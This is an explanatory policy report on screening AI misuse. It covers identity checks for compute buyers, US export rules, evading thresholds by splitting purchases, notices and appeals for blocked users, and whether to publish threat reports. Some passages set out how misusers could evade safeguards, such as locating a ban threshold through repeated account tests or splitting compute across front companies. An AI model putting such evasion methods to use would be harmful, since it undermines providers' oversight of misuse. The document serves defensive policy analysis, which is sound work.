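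AI providers have one advantage over Twitter in 2013. Twitter had little evidence by which to judge a dormant account before a spammer used it, and the spammer could then profit quickly. Many AI misusers need an account to keep working through a long project or thousands of requests, which gives the provider more behaviour to judge and more time to act. The most useful price for providers to know is that of an account that survives until the misuser's work is done, but nobody appears to have published one.

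## Identity checks for buyers of compute and powerful models

A know-your-customer check makes new accounts harder to open because it requires evidence, such as a passport or company records, that is more difficult to fake than an email address or phone number. Governments have focused on companies that rent out large amounts of computing power, or compute. AI companies have begun to check some users of their most capable models.

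### Egan and Heim's proposal

When Egan and Heim wrote their proposal in 2023, US export controls restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips through the cloud. Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on renting. A seller loses control of a chip once it is exported, whereas a cloud provider can see how much compute a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

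Under the scheme, providers would check customers' identities, and the US Commerce Department would set the rules and penalise providers that ignored them. The check would apply once a customer's total use reached the GPT-4-level threshold, which would take an estimated $50 million of compute. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can calculate this total without looking at a customer's code or data. They would set warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold, and cut off anyone who reached it without completing the check.

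The provider would record the name, birth date, nationality, home address and ID number of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the customer company or has substantial control over it. It would check these details against government registries and watch for use that didn't fit the customer's stated purpose. It would also have to report high-risk customers. Signs of high risk include strong links to a country of concern, unclear funding and a request for far more compute than the leading models need.

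The threshold has to change over time because two trends make a fixed one less accurate. Egan and Heim expected the compute used for training to keep doubling every six to 12 months, which would multiply it by 8 to 64 over three years. A fixed threshold would then cover more and more developers who are far from the frontier, which is a reason to raise it. Better algorithms also achieve the same results with less compute. If the amount needed halved every year, a model that required the full threshold in 2023 would require an eighth of it in 2026, and its developer would escape the check unless the threshold were lowered. Egan and Heim therefore wanted government and industry to review it regularly.

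Their scheme left out the compute used to run finished models, although they acknowledged that some small models already raise concerns about chemical weapons. It would therefore miss most of the misusers described in AI companies' reports, who use models that someone else trained. It is better suited to finding organisations that train their own powerful models.

### What US law requires

The Commerce Department proposed a broader identity check in January 2024. US cloud providers and their foreign resellers would have to verify foreign customers' identities and report the use of their services for large AI training runs (Arnold & Porter, *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification*, 2024). The Secretary of Commerce could exempt some providers and restrict customers from particular countries. Each provider would need a written, risk-based identification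 programme (Kelley Drye, *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services*). Public comments closed in April 2024, but the department does not appear to have issued a final rule.

Congress has considered bills that address the same gap. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act 369 to 22 in January 2026, eeNews Europe reported. It would let the Commerce Department control remote access to restricted chips as well as their export. The bill was still moving through Congress in late July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026). The think tank IAPS argues in *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly. A second bill, introduced in June, would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China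 AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026).

A rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026, but it regulates the export of chips. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) took the position in 2009, and reaffirmed it in 2014, that renting out computing capacity was not an export. The new rule narrows that position. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced chips now needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies that are based, or whose ultimate parent is based, in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo.

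"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), a measure that combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip from 2022, has a TPP of about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that data centres already serving such customers above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

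The rule will require a data centre to find out where its customers and their parent companies are based, but it does not require every cloud provider to identify its customers. Because the rule applies only to exports and transfers, it also seems to leave out chips that never leave the United States. The 2024 proposal would cover foreign customers of data centres that use those chips, so the US still appears to lack the general identity check that Egan and Heim wanted.

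### Staying below a published threshold

A compute threshold is a public screening rule, so customers can stay under it by using a little less compute or splitting their purchases. Some responses are legal and begin immediately. On the day the November rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised data centre operators to consider using separate compute for customers from the listed countries. Operators may do this simply to comply, but the advice shows that a published threshold can change how companies organise their business before anyone enforces it.

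Honest customers also have a reason to stay below a threshold if crossing it means paperwork, delay or the risk of a refusal. A regulator can estimate how many customers do this by counting those just below and just above the threshold. Suppose there would normally be 100 in each group. If the regulator finds 160 below and 40 above, about 60 have probably reduced or split their use. The provider's billing records are enough for this estimate, but they don't show which of the 160 have something to hide.

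Experience with cash reporting suggests that buyers who deliberately stay below a threshold should not all be treated as suspects. In a 2017 audit, the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration, which oversees the US tax agency, examined a sample of cases in which the agency had pursued people's money for structuring, meaning breaking up transactions to avoid the $10,000 reporting rule. In about nine out of ten, the money came from legal sources. The sample covers only cases the agency chose to pursue, not everyone who evaded the rule, but it shows that deliberately staying below a threshold can be weak evidence of a more serious crime.

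Unlike cash, compute can become less useful when it is divided. Training a large model usually takes thousands of chips with fast connections between them, so a developer who splits the work among several providers may lose much of the benefit of having the chips. Egan and Heim also expected few customers to come close to the threshold by chance, because most AI projects use either far less compute or far more. An account at 80% of the threshold is therefore unusual enough to justify asking the customer about it. These advantages would shrink if training methods depended less on fast connections.

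### Adding up divided purchases

The main remedy for divided purchases is to add them together, starting with each customer's use over time. The November rule limits how much capacity a data centre provides at once, whereas Egan and Heim's threshold applies to the total a customer has used. Running at 40% of their top speed, 760 H100s would take a little over two years to perform the roughly 2 × 10²⁵ operations that outsiders estimate were used to train GPT-4. A limit on total use can therefore stop a project that a capacity limit might only slow, as long as the provider's records go back far enough.

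Identity checks also have to add up purchases across locations and related companies. The November rule combines "linked data centers", which share work and data as a single system, and traces subsidiaries to their ultimate parent. It is less clear how the rule would treat a customer that rents from several unconnected operators and stays below the limit at each. An earlier US rule, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, had a small-quantity exception of up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* notes that the exception didn't limit the number of shipments. Counting the yearly total made it pointless to split an order into smaller shipments, but a limit per recipient can't by itself stop an owner from using several recipients. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule and has now formally withdrawn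 most of it.

A separate US rule would extend export restrictions from listed companies to their affiliates, but BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) delays it until 10 January 2027.

Adding up purchases across competing providers is harder still, because the providers would have to share information about customers. US competition law may restrict that, although Egan and Heim point out that the authorities have accepted similar sharing about cybersecurity threats. Egan and Heim suggest private set intersection, a technique that lets two providers find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest of their lists. It works only if the customer gives both providers matching details. If a buyer uses a different front company with each provider, the providers will find a match only if they compare the front companies' real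 owners.

Providers can also keep records on customers well below the threshold and review some of them at random. Suppose an organisation needs ten times the threshold and splits the project among companies that each cost a hypothetical $1,000 to set up. The provider checks a random 10% of accounts, and checking any of these companies' accounts exposes the project.

| Level each account must stay below | Accounts needed | Cost of the companies | Chance that a random check exposes the project |
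|---|---|---|---|
| The full threshold | 11 | $11,000 | 69% |
| Half the threshold | 21 | $21,000 | 89% |
| A tenth of the threshold | 101 | $101,000 | Over 99.9% |

The cost of the companies would not deter anyone here. Ten times the threshold is about $500 million of compute at the estimated price of GPT-4's training, so even 101 companies would add only 0.02% to the cost. The random checks matter much more, because each additional account is another chance of discovery. In practice, a reviewer may not recognise that one account belongs to a larger project, which would lower the chances in the last column.

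A lower threshold also covers many more honest customers, and adding up the compute used by related accounts can create false positives. A university's 40 laboratories may together exceed a threshold that none of them comes near alone. When a combined total is high, it is therefore sensible to ask what the compute is for before cutting anyone off.

### Asking for an anonymous company

Checks on corporate customers are only as reliable as the evidence of who owns the company. Under international standards, firms that set up companies for clients should identify the real owners. In *Global Shell Games* (2012), Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested whether they do.

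The three researchers posed as consultants who wanted to set up a company confidentially and sent more than 7,400 emails to over 3,700 firms in about 180 countries. They varied the emails at random. Some appeared to come from low-risk customers, and others from people whose background suggested corruption or terrorist financing. Some mentioned the international rules or the penalties for breaking them, and others offered to pay extra for confidentiality.

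Of the replies, 48% did not ask for proper identification, and 22% asked for no identity documents. Firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States and Britain. Reminding firms of the rules did not make them more likely to comply, even when the email mentioned penalties. Offering firms extra money made them considerably less likely to ask for certified documents.

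At those rates, someone could get an anonymous company without forging anything or even learning how the check works. If each reply had an independent 48% chance of omitting a proper check, three replies would give an 86% chance of finding at least one firm that omitted it, and five would give 96%. The search might take longer in practice, since many firms never answered and some might have asked for documents before completing a sale. Even so, getting around the check could take only as long as sending a few dozen emails.

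A large fine against a competitor shows firms that a law is being enforced, and banks began to comply with cash reporting rules after regulators fined one of them. A stranger's email about the law gives no such sign, which may explain why firms did not respond to a mention of penalties. Together, the two cases suggest that publishing a duty to check customers achieves little until regulators punish firms that ignore it.

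Compute providers should be easier to supervise than thousands of small company-formation firms. Only a few companies can supply enough chips to train a frontier model, and they have reputations and government contracts to protect. Resellers are more like the firms in the audit, which is a good reason for the 2024 proposal to include them. A regulator could copy the researchers' method by posing as a suspicious customer and recording which companies ask for documents. This would measure compliance directly, and sending 7,400 emails costs little compared with the harm one badly chosen customer could do.

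Egan and Heim hoped that a US register of beneficial owners, due to start in January 2024, would make front companies easier to detect. In March 2025 the Treasury's financial crime agency exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners. Providers therefore can't use the register to find out who owns a new American company and have to obtain and check that information themselves.

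### Verified access to models

AI companies use identity checks in two ways. They can ask for documents after an account looks suspicious, or they can reserve some capabilities for verified users.

Checking only suspicious accounts limits the burden on honest users. In the earlier example of a million accounts with 100 misusers, the detector flagged 90 of them and about 1,000 honest users. Suppose 95% of honest users can and will prove their identity, and 10% of misusers pass the check with someone else's documents.

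| Provider's response | Honest users who lose access | Misusers who keep access |
|---|---|---|
| Bans every flagged account | 1,000 | 10 |
| Asks only flagged accounts for identification | 50 | 19 |
| Asks everyone for identification | 50,000 | 10 |

Asking flagged users for identification, instead of banning them outright, spares 950 honest people and lets nine more misusers stay. Asking everyone stops no more misusers than banning the flagged accounts and shuts out 50 times as many honest people. These numbers depend on the invented pass rates, but when misusers are rare, checking everyone will usually shut out many honest people for each misuser it stops, because even a small share of honest users without suitable documents is a large number of people. This reasoning supports Anthropic's checks on suspicious accounts more than its routine checks.

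In April 2025, OpenAI began requiring organisations to verify their identity before using some of its most advanced models through its programming interface. A person had to show a government ID from a supported country, and each ID could verify only one organisation every 90 days. This limit has little effect on an honest company, which needs to verify only once. Someone whose accounts keep getting banned needs a different ID for each replacement within the 90 days, so the faster the provider detects the accounts, the more IDs they need. Keeping one account active at all times takes three IDs if each account lasts 30 days and nine if each lasts ten. A network of 5,380 accounts, the size of Moonshot's campaign, would need about 16,000 IDs if each account lasted 30 days.

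The other kind of check gives verified people more freedom. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program lets security professionals apply to use Claude for legitimate work that its safeguards might otherwise block, such as penetration testing, in which a client authorises someone to try to break into its systems. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, launched in February 2026, lets individuals verify their identity and companies request access for whole teams. A developer can ask applicants for evidence that a client has given permission, which a classifier can't verify from the request alone.

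Identity checks may be useful mainly because a verified person has more to lose if caught. A ban can follow them to a new account, and the police can find them, so the provider can deter misuse with fewer random reviews. This doesn't work if the person used someone else's documents. Proof of identity also doesn't show what someone intends to do, and verified accounts are more attractive to steal because they come with looser safeguards. Providers should therefore keep monitoring verified users, perhaps more closely than others.

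Neither company appears to have published how many applicants it turns down, how many of those were honest, or how many verified accounts it later banned for misuse, though these numbers would be easy to collect. A low refusal rate would be weak evidence by itself, since it could result from either careful applicants or lax checks. The rate of later bans would be more informative, especially if the company compared it with the rate among similar unverified users.

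### Privacy and exclusion

Identity checks create collections of documents that criminals would want to steal. In October 2025 Discord, a chat service, disclosed that a breach at an outside contractor may have exposed ID photos of about 70,000 users. People can't change their birth date or face after a theft the way they can change a password.

Providers can reduce this risk by deleting documents after the check and keeping only the result. But this would weaken account linkage, because they could no longer tell when a banned person had returned with the same passport. They could instead keep a scrambled version of the document number, which allows comparison without revealing the number. A thief who had the key used for the scrambling might still recover the number by trying every possible one, so providers would have to protect that key.

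Privacy is a weaker objection to checks on large compute customers. Egan and Heim argue that these customers already give their banks most of the same information, and that providers can measure compute use without access to customers' data. Without that access, however, it is harder to verify what customers are doing. Some cloud services use hardware that prevents even the provider from seeing a customer's work, and from the outside, training a model can look much like running one. Egan and Heim suggest relying on information the provider already has, such as the type of chips, the connections between them and the hours used.

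Checking customers could also be expensive. Financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion in the United States and $274.1 billion worldwide on preventing financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim reply that a high compute threshold would affect only a few customers, all of them able to spend tens of millions of dollars. Their argument doesn't apply to the 2024 proposal, which would cover foreign customers of cloud infrastructure generally, including small businesses and individuals. The argument also gets weaker each time the government lowers the threshold to catch customers who split up their purchases.

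Honest people can fail a check for reasons unrelated to how they would use a model. They may lack a passport, live in an unsupported country or work for an organisation too new to have records. The November rule goes further and treats the location of a company's headquarters as the deciding signal. That location is hard to fake and easy to check, but it is weak evidence of what a particular customer plans to do. A data centre would need a licence to serve either a Chinese hospital or a Chinese weapons laboratory that used enough compute. The rule includes an exception for commercial recommendation systems, and licensing allows some judgement of individual cases. Egan and Heim preferred to identify customers first, then use what the government learned to impose narrower restrictions.

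### Access outside the check

Even a perfect identity check at sign-up can't stop criminals from later stealing the customer's credentials and using the account. Egan and Heim's scheme partly addresses this by requiring providers to watch for use that doesn't match the customer's stated purpose. If a company that said it was running a customer service chatbot suddenly begins training a large model, the provider should call it, whether its credentials were stolen or it misstated its purpose.

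Stricter checks in one country may also send customers to another. Egan and Heim estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide had enough power for a large training run, most of them owned by US companies. That gives the United States considerable influence, but Egan and Heim warned that if it acted alone, privacy-conscious customers could move to foreign providers. They proposed an international body like the one that sets standards for banks. The shell-company audit suggests that agreed standards won't be enough, since firms in some of the countries that promoted the banking rules applied them poorly. The November rule instead uses US control over chips. It also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying US companies. Morrison Foerster reports that BIS saw a risk of diversion in those countries.

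Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the largest gap. Once someone has a copy, no provider can ask for identification or close an account. Running a model takes far less compute than training one, so the user may never reach a compute threshold either. Identity checks can still delay misuse, but only while the models behind them are more capable than the ones people can download. The government can intervene earlier, when a developer trains the model or decides whether to release it. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, would have controlled the export of some advanced closed models' weights but not those of open models, and the November rule removed that control.

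## What blocked users are told: notices, appeals and published reports

Misusers can infer a screening rule from blocks and bans, and they can learn more from the messages a provider sends. A notice may identify the request or the policy behind the decision, and a successful appeal shows what kind of explanation a reviewer accepts. People the provider has never blocked can also read its published policies and threat reports. Honest users need much of the same information to get a mistake corrected, and European law entitles some of them to it.

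### The duty to give reasons

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to explain why they restrict a user. Under Article 17, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, this duty covers bans, partial suspensions, hidden or removed content and stopped payments, if the provider acts because the user's content was illegal or broke its terms. The notice must give the facts behind the decision, any use of automated tools, which term the content broke and why, and how to contest the decision.

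The provider must give these reasons by the date the restriction starts, so it can wait before banning an account, but it can't ban first and explain later. Silent restrictions, such as the hidden downgrades that Anthropic made visible after Fable 5's launch, would be hard to defend if they count as suspending part of a service.

The explanation only has to be "as precise and specific as reasonably possible under the given circumstances". A provider could argue that the risk of evasion is one of those circumstances, and name the policy and conversation involved but not the signal or threshold that triggered the block. But the user must learn enough to make a real appeal, so a notice that mentions only "a violation of our usage policies" probably isn't specific enough.

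Article 17 makes an exception for deceptive high-volume commercial content, which covers a lot of spam. The exception depends on the type of content, not on whether an explanation would help someone evade the rule. It doesn't obviously cover a person who wants help with a weapon, or a laboratory that collects a competitor's outputs through thousands of accounts, so either might have a better claim to an explanation than a spammer.

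The duty also has gaps. It applies only if the provider has the user's contact details, and the notice goes to the account holder. When criminals use a stolen API key, the account holder is the victim, who benefits from the warning. People who buy access through a reseller may get no notice. A provider that bans someone for being in an unsupported country or failing an identity check may not have to give reasons under Article 17, because it isn't acting on the user's content.

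### Is a chatbot a hosting service?

Nobody has settled whether Article 17 applies to ordinary conversations with a chatbot. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' prompts and the customised versions of ChatGPT, called GPTs, that users build. The obvious objection is that users want answers, and storage is incidental. They answer the same objection about search engines by arguing that these services can't work as users expect without keeping what users type. They acknowledge that scholars still disagree about where search engines fit in the DSA.

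The European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet additional duties, such as assessing the risks its service creates for society. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) explain in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, which has 159.1 million users in the EU, and leaves the status of the chat function open. The recitals of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) allow for this split, because each rule applies only to a company's services that fall within its scope.

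Under the DSA, a company that rents out computing power might have to give a banned customer reasons but not offer an appeal. The DSA generally treats cloud computing as hosting, but not as an "online platform" when it only provides the infrastructure for someone else's service. Article 17, which requires the reasons, applies to all hosting services, while the rules on internal appeals and outside dispute bodies apply only to online platforms.

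OpenAI's reports on ChatGPT under the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) don't establish whether it is a hosting service, because the basic reporting duty also covers other kinds of services. In its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter*, OpenAI tells users they can challenge "certain" moderation decisions under the DSA's appeal rules, but doesn't list which ones.

### Explaining an automated decision

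The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a separate right to an explanation when a decision based solely on automated processing of personal data has legal or similarly significant effects on them. They can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the decision was necessary for a contract, they can also demand human intervention and contest the result.

In the leading case, an Austrian operator refused a customer, CK, a phone contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her a poor risk. But the information the agency had given her suggested that her credit was very good. The agency argued that trade secrets excused it from explaining more.

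In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that the agency had to explain to CK the procedure and principles it had actually applied, so that she could understand which of her data it had used. A formula would not be enough, nor would a description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that the agency could tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

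Telling people what would have changed a decision is sensible for credit but risky in misuse screening. An applicant who is told that a higher income would have got them the contract learns how to become a better borrower, but a misuser who is told that fewer requests per day would have kept their account open learns how to avoid detection. Even a list of the data used could reveal that the provider compares payment details or the timing of requests.

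The ruling offers a way to limit this damage. A company that believes an explanation would expose a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. The judges rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. An AI company therefore can't cite trade secrets to refuse every request to explain its detection methods, but it doesn't have to disclose them to everyone who asks. The procedure also covers other people's rights and freedoms, which might include the safety of potential victims, though the case did not test that.

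The procedure can be too slow to help a researcher who has lost access to a model. An Austrian court ruled against the agency in October 2019, and the EU judgment came more than five years later.

It is also unclear how many AI bans this right covers. A single blocked request will rarely have a significant effect on someone, but losing an account they need for work might. A decision can fall outside the rule if a human reviews it, although a reviewer who simply confirms every flag may not be enough. OpenAI's *DSA Transparency Report* for 2024 states that human reviewers typically made the individual findings that could lead to an account's termination. Companies screened as customers do not have this right, because the GDPR protects only natural persons. The Austrian case also shows that the duty can fall on an outside firm that supplies a score, even if another company acts on it.

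### California's rules on redaction

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) regulates what large AI developers tell the public, but not what they tell blocked users. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and requires those with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage in a single incident. It mostly doesn't cover screening for ordinary fraud or spam.

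The framework has to explain how the developer sets thresholds for when a model's capabilities become dangerous. This requirement doesn't cover the scores at which an account gets flagged. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They have to describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A developer can therefore publish that it monitors accounts for biological misuse without revealing the signals it looks for. But it can't make materially misleading statements about how it manages these risks, so it should be careful about publishing a false screening rule.

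### Saying less, or saying it later

Providers can reveal less about their screening rules by keeping notices general, delaying bans or banning accounts in groups. Delays slow each test of a rule. Suppose a misuser wants to locate a score threshold to within 1% of its possible range. If each result arrives immediately and halves the remaining range, the search takes seven results and might be over in minutes. If the provider announces bans only once a week, the misuser has to wait or use more accounts.

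| Accounts tested per week | Weeks needed | Accounts needed, at most | Cost at $15 each | Cost at $200 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 7 | $105 | $1,400 |
| 9 | 2 | 18 | $270 | $3,600 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | $1,485 | $19,800 |

Issuing bans weekly means that finding the threshold takes weeks instead of minutes, but someone who can get accounts cheaply can avoid most of that delay. Delay, like secrecy, therefore works best when identities are expensive or the provider can link them. Real thresholds are also harder to find than this one, because a misuser can't set an account's score exactly.

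If a provider bans accounts only once a week, a detected account stays open for an extra three and a half days on average, and the misuse continues. At the peak rate of Alibaba's campaign, three million exchanges a day, that delay would allow over ten million more exchanges. A provider can limit the harm by blocking dangerous answers immediately and delaying only the ban, though each block gives the misuser some information.

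Little evidence shows how well any of this works against real misusers. Twitter's 2013 purge hit many merchants at once, and their stock of working accounts partly recovered within two weeks, but nobody compared the purge with suspending the same accounts gradually. No AI company appears to have published a comparison of immediate and delayed bans, or of general and specific notices. A company could compare ban timings by assigning low-risk cases to different delays and recording how soon the same behaviour returned.

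A more generous approach is to warn users before banning them. In its 2024 report, OpenAI describes an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they could lose access. Honest users can then change course, but misusers learn that their accounts have attracted attention while they still have access. OpenAI counts these warnings as suspensions of service in its 2025 figures, so the totals overstate how many people lost access.

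Vague notices mostly hurt honest users, who don't know why they were blocked. Suppose the provider in the earlier million-account example bans all 1,090 accounts it flagged, about 1,000 of which belong to honest users. If naming the conversation behind each ban raised the share of honest users who win their accounts back from 40% to 60%, about 200 more of them would regain access. In the worst case, all 100 misusers on the service would learn from the notices how to avoid detection. That trade could be acceptable for spam but terrible for biological weapons, so it makes sense to write more specific notices for less dangerous categories.

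### What appeals can correct

An appeal lets a provider keep its notice short and still correct mistakes. OpenAI generally offers one to users whose accounts it terminates, and a human reviews it. The reviewer can ask for evidence of legitimate work, such as a client's permission for a security test, and grant or deny the appeal without revealing the signal that led to the ban. But a misuser whose appeal succeeds learns which story worked, and language models make it easy to write many stories. Reviewers should therefore rely more on evidence that is hard to fake than on a convincing story.

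Experience with social media suggests that appeals correct many errors. The European Commission reports that platforms reversed 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users appealed internally under the Digital Services Act. Anthropic reversed about 11% of appealed bans in the first half of 2026. The lower rate doesn't show that Anthropic makes fewer mistakes, because banning a user is very different from removing a post, and a company can also have a low reversal rate because it rejects valid appeals.

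Appeals are also weak evidence about users who never appeal. Anthropic received appeals equal to about 3.5% of its bans. If the only users it wrongly banned were those whose accounts it restored, there were 42,000 of them. If the users who didn't appeal were innocent as often as those who did, there were about 1.2 million. The true number is probably between these, since innocent people have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by having reviewers re-examine a random sample of bans that nobody appealed.

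Outside review is a further check, but only if the reviewer can see the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe is a private body that settles disputes between users and social media platforms under the DSA. By August 2025 it had made over 1,500 decisions, more than three-quarters of them against the platform, according to its *Transparency Report* (2025). Users won some of these cases because the platform sent no content to review, so the figure isn't an error rate. In the vast majority of disputes over suspended accounts, platforms could not or would not supply the content needed for independent review, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026).

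AI companies would have more reason to refuse, because a transcript might contain dangerous instructions, or the company might have deleted it under a customer's privacy agreement. An outside reviewer would need secure access to the evidence, much as a European court can examine a trade secret without showing it to the other side.

### Should companies publish what they detect?

Providers use threat reports to tell the public how they recognised misuse, and people disagree about whether this does more good than harm. Anthropic argues that it has a responsibility to disclose malicious use, and that its findings help other developers spot the same patterns and give governments and civil society a clearer view of new threats. Publication also lets outsiders question a company's claim that its bans were justified, which they would otherwise have to take on trust.

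The objection to detailed reports is that they can help attackers evade detection. The people in a published case already know they were caught, but others using the same approach may learn from the report that they should change it. Anthropic's own findings give this concern some support. After describing the Russian group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security products detected it, Anthropic concluded that capable attackers could now, at least in theory, get around new detections faster than defenders can develop and deploy them.

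That finding also weakens the case for secrecy. If attackers can tell from their own failures that a defence has changed, keeping the report private delays them only a little. The published detail also stays useful to other defenders for less time, so they need it quickly. The decision to publish depends on whether misusers would learn something from the report that they couldn't soon learn from being blocked, and whether other companies can act on it first.

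Companies can publish error rates, numbers of returning users and recovery times while revealing almost nothing about how to evade a rule. Outsiders most need these figures to judge whether screening works. The specific signals used in screening are the most useful information to both other providers and misusers, so companies have good reason to share them privately first, although this leaves out small developers and the public.

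Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that ChatGPT's designation under the DSA will also let vetted researchers request data from OpenAI to study risks to society and test whether its countermeasures are adequate. Other researchers can get only data that is already publicly accessible. Vetted access could allow independent checks without publishing the rule, but how much of OpenAI's misuse screening a request could cover is uncertain while the chat function's status remains unsettled.

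A company could measure the harm from publishing its findings on misuse by releasing a random half immediately and the rest three months later. If the published patterns of misuse disappeared from its traffic much sooner than the others, the reports would probably be helping misusers adapt. The company would have to check that the misusers had changed their behaviour and not left the service.

### Security when the design is known

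Cryptographers have long assumed that opponents will learn how a system works. In 1883 the Dutch linguist and cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy captures the whole system except the key. Engineers now apply Kerckhoffs's principle widely, and it is a strong argument against defences that depend on keeping their design secret.

Anthropic similarly writes that "security through obscurity" is no longer viable now that AI can make sense of unusual computer systems. It was discussing networks that criminals break into, not its own screening, and it keeps many details of its classifiers private. The two positions are compatible because a statistical classifier differs from a cipher in ways that make some secrecy reasonable.

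A cipher's security depends on a secret key that its owner can replace in seconds. A common key length allows about 3 × 10³⁸ keys, and with a good cipher, a wrong guess rules out only one of them. A classifier's secrets are spread across its training data, signals and thresholds, and replacing them can take weeks. Each block or approval also helps an attacker predict the result for similar requests, which is why seven results were enough to find the threshold in the earlier example.

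Keeping a classifier's design secret can make its mistakes harder to find, but it doesn't remove them. A misuser who finds a harmful request that the classifier allows can use it without knowing why it got through. Publishing the design could let independent experts find such requests first, as they do with flaws in ciphers, but the provider might be unable to fix a mistake without blocking more honest people.

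Some parts of screening fit the principle much better. In random reviews, the secret selection works like a key, and the provider can change it every day. Verified access can also remain effective when everyone knows the requirements, if the provider can quickly revoke stolen or borrowed credentials.
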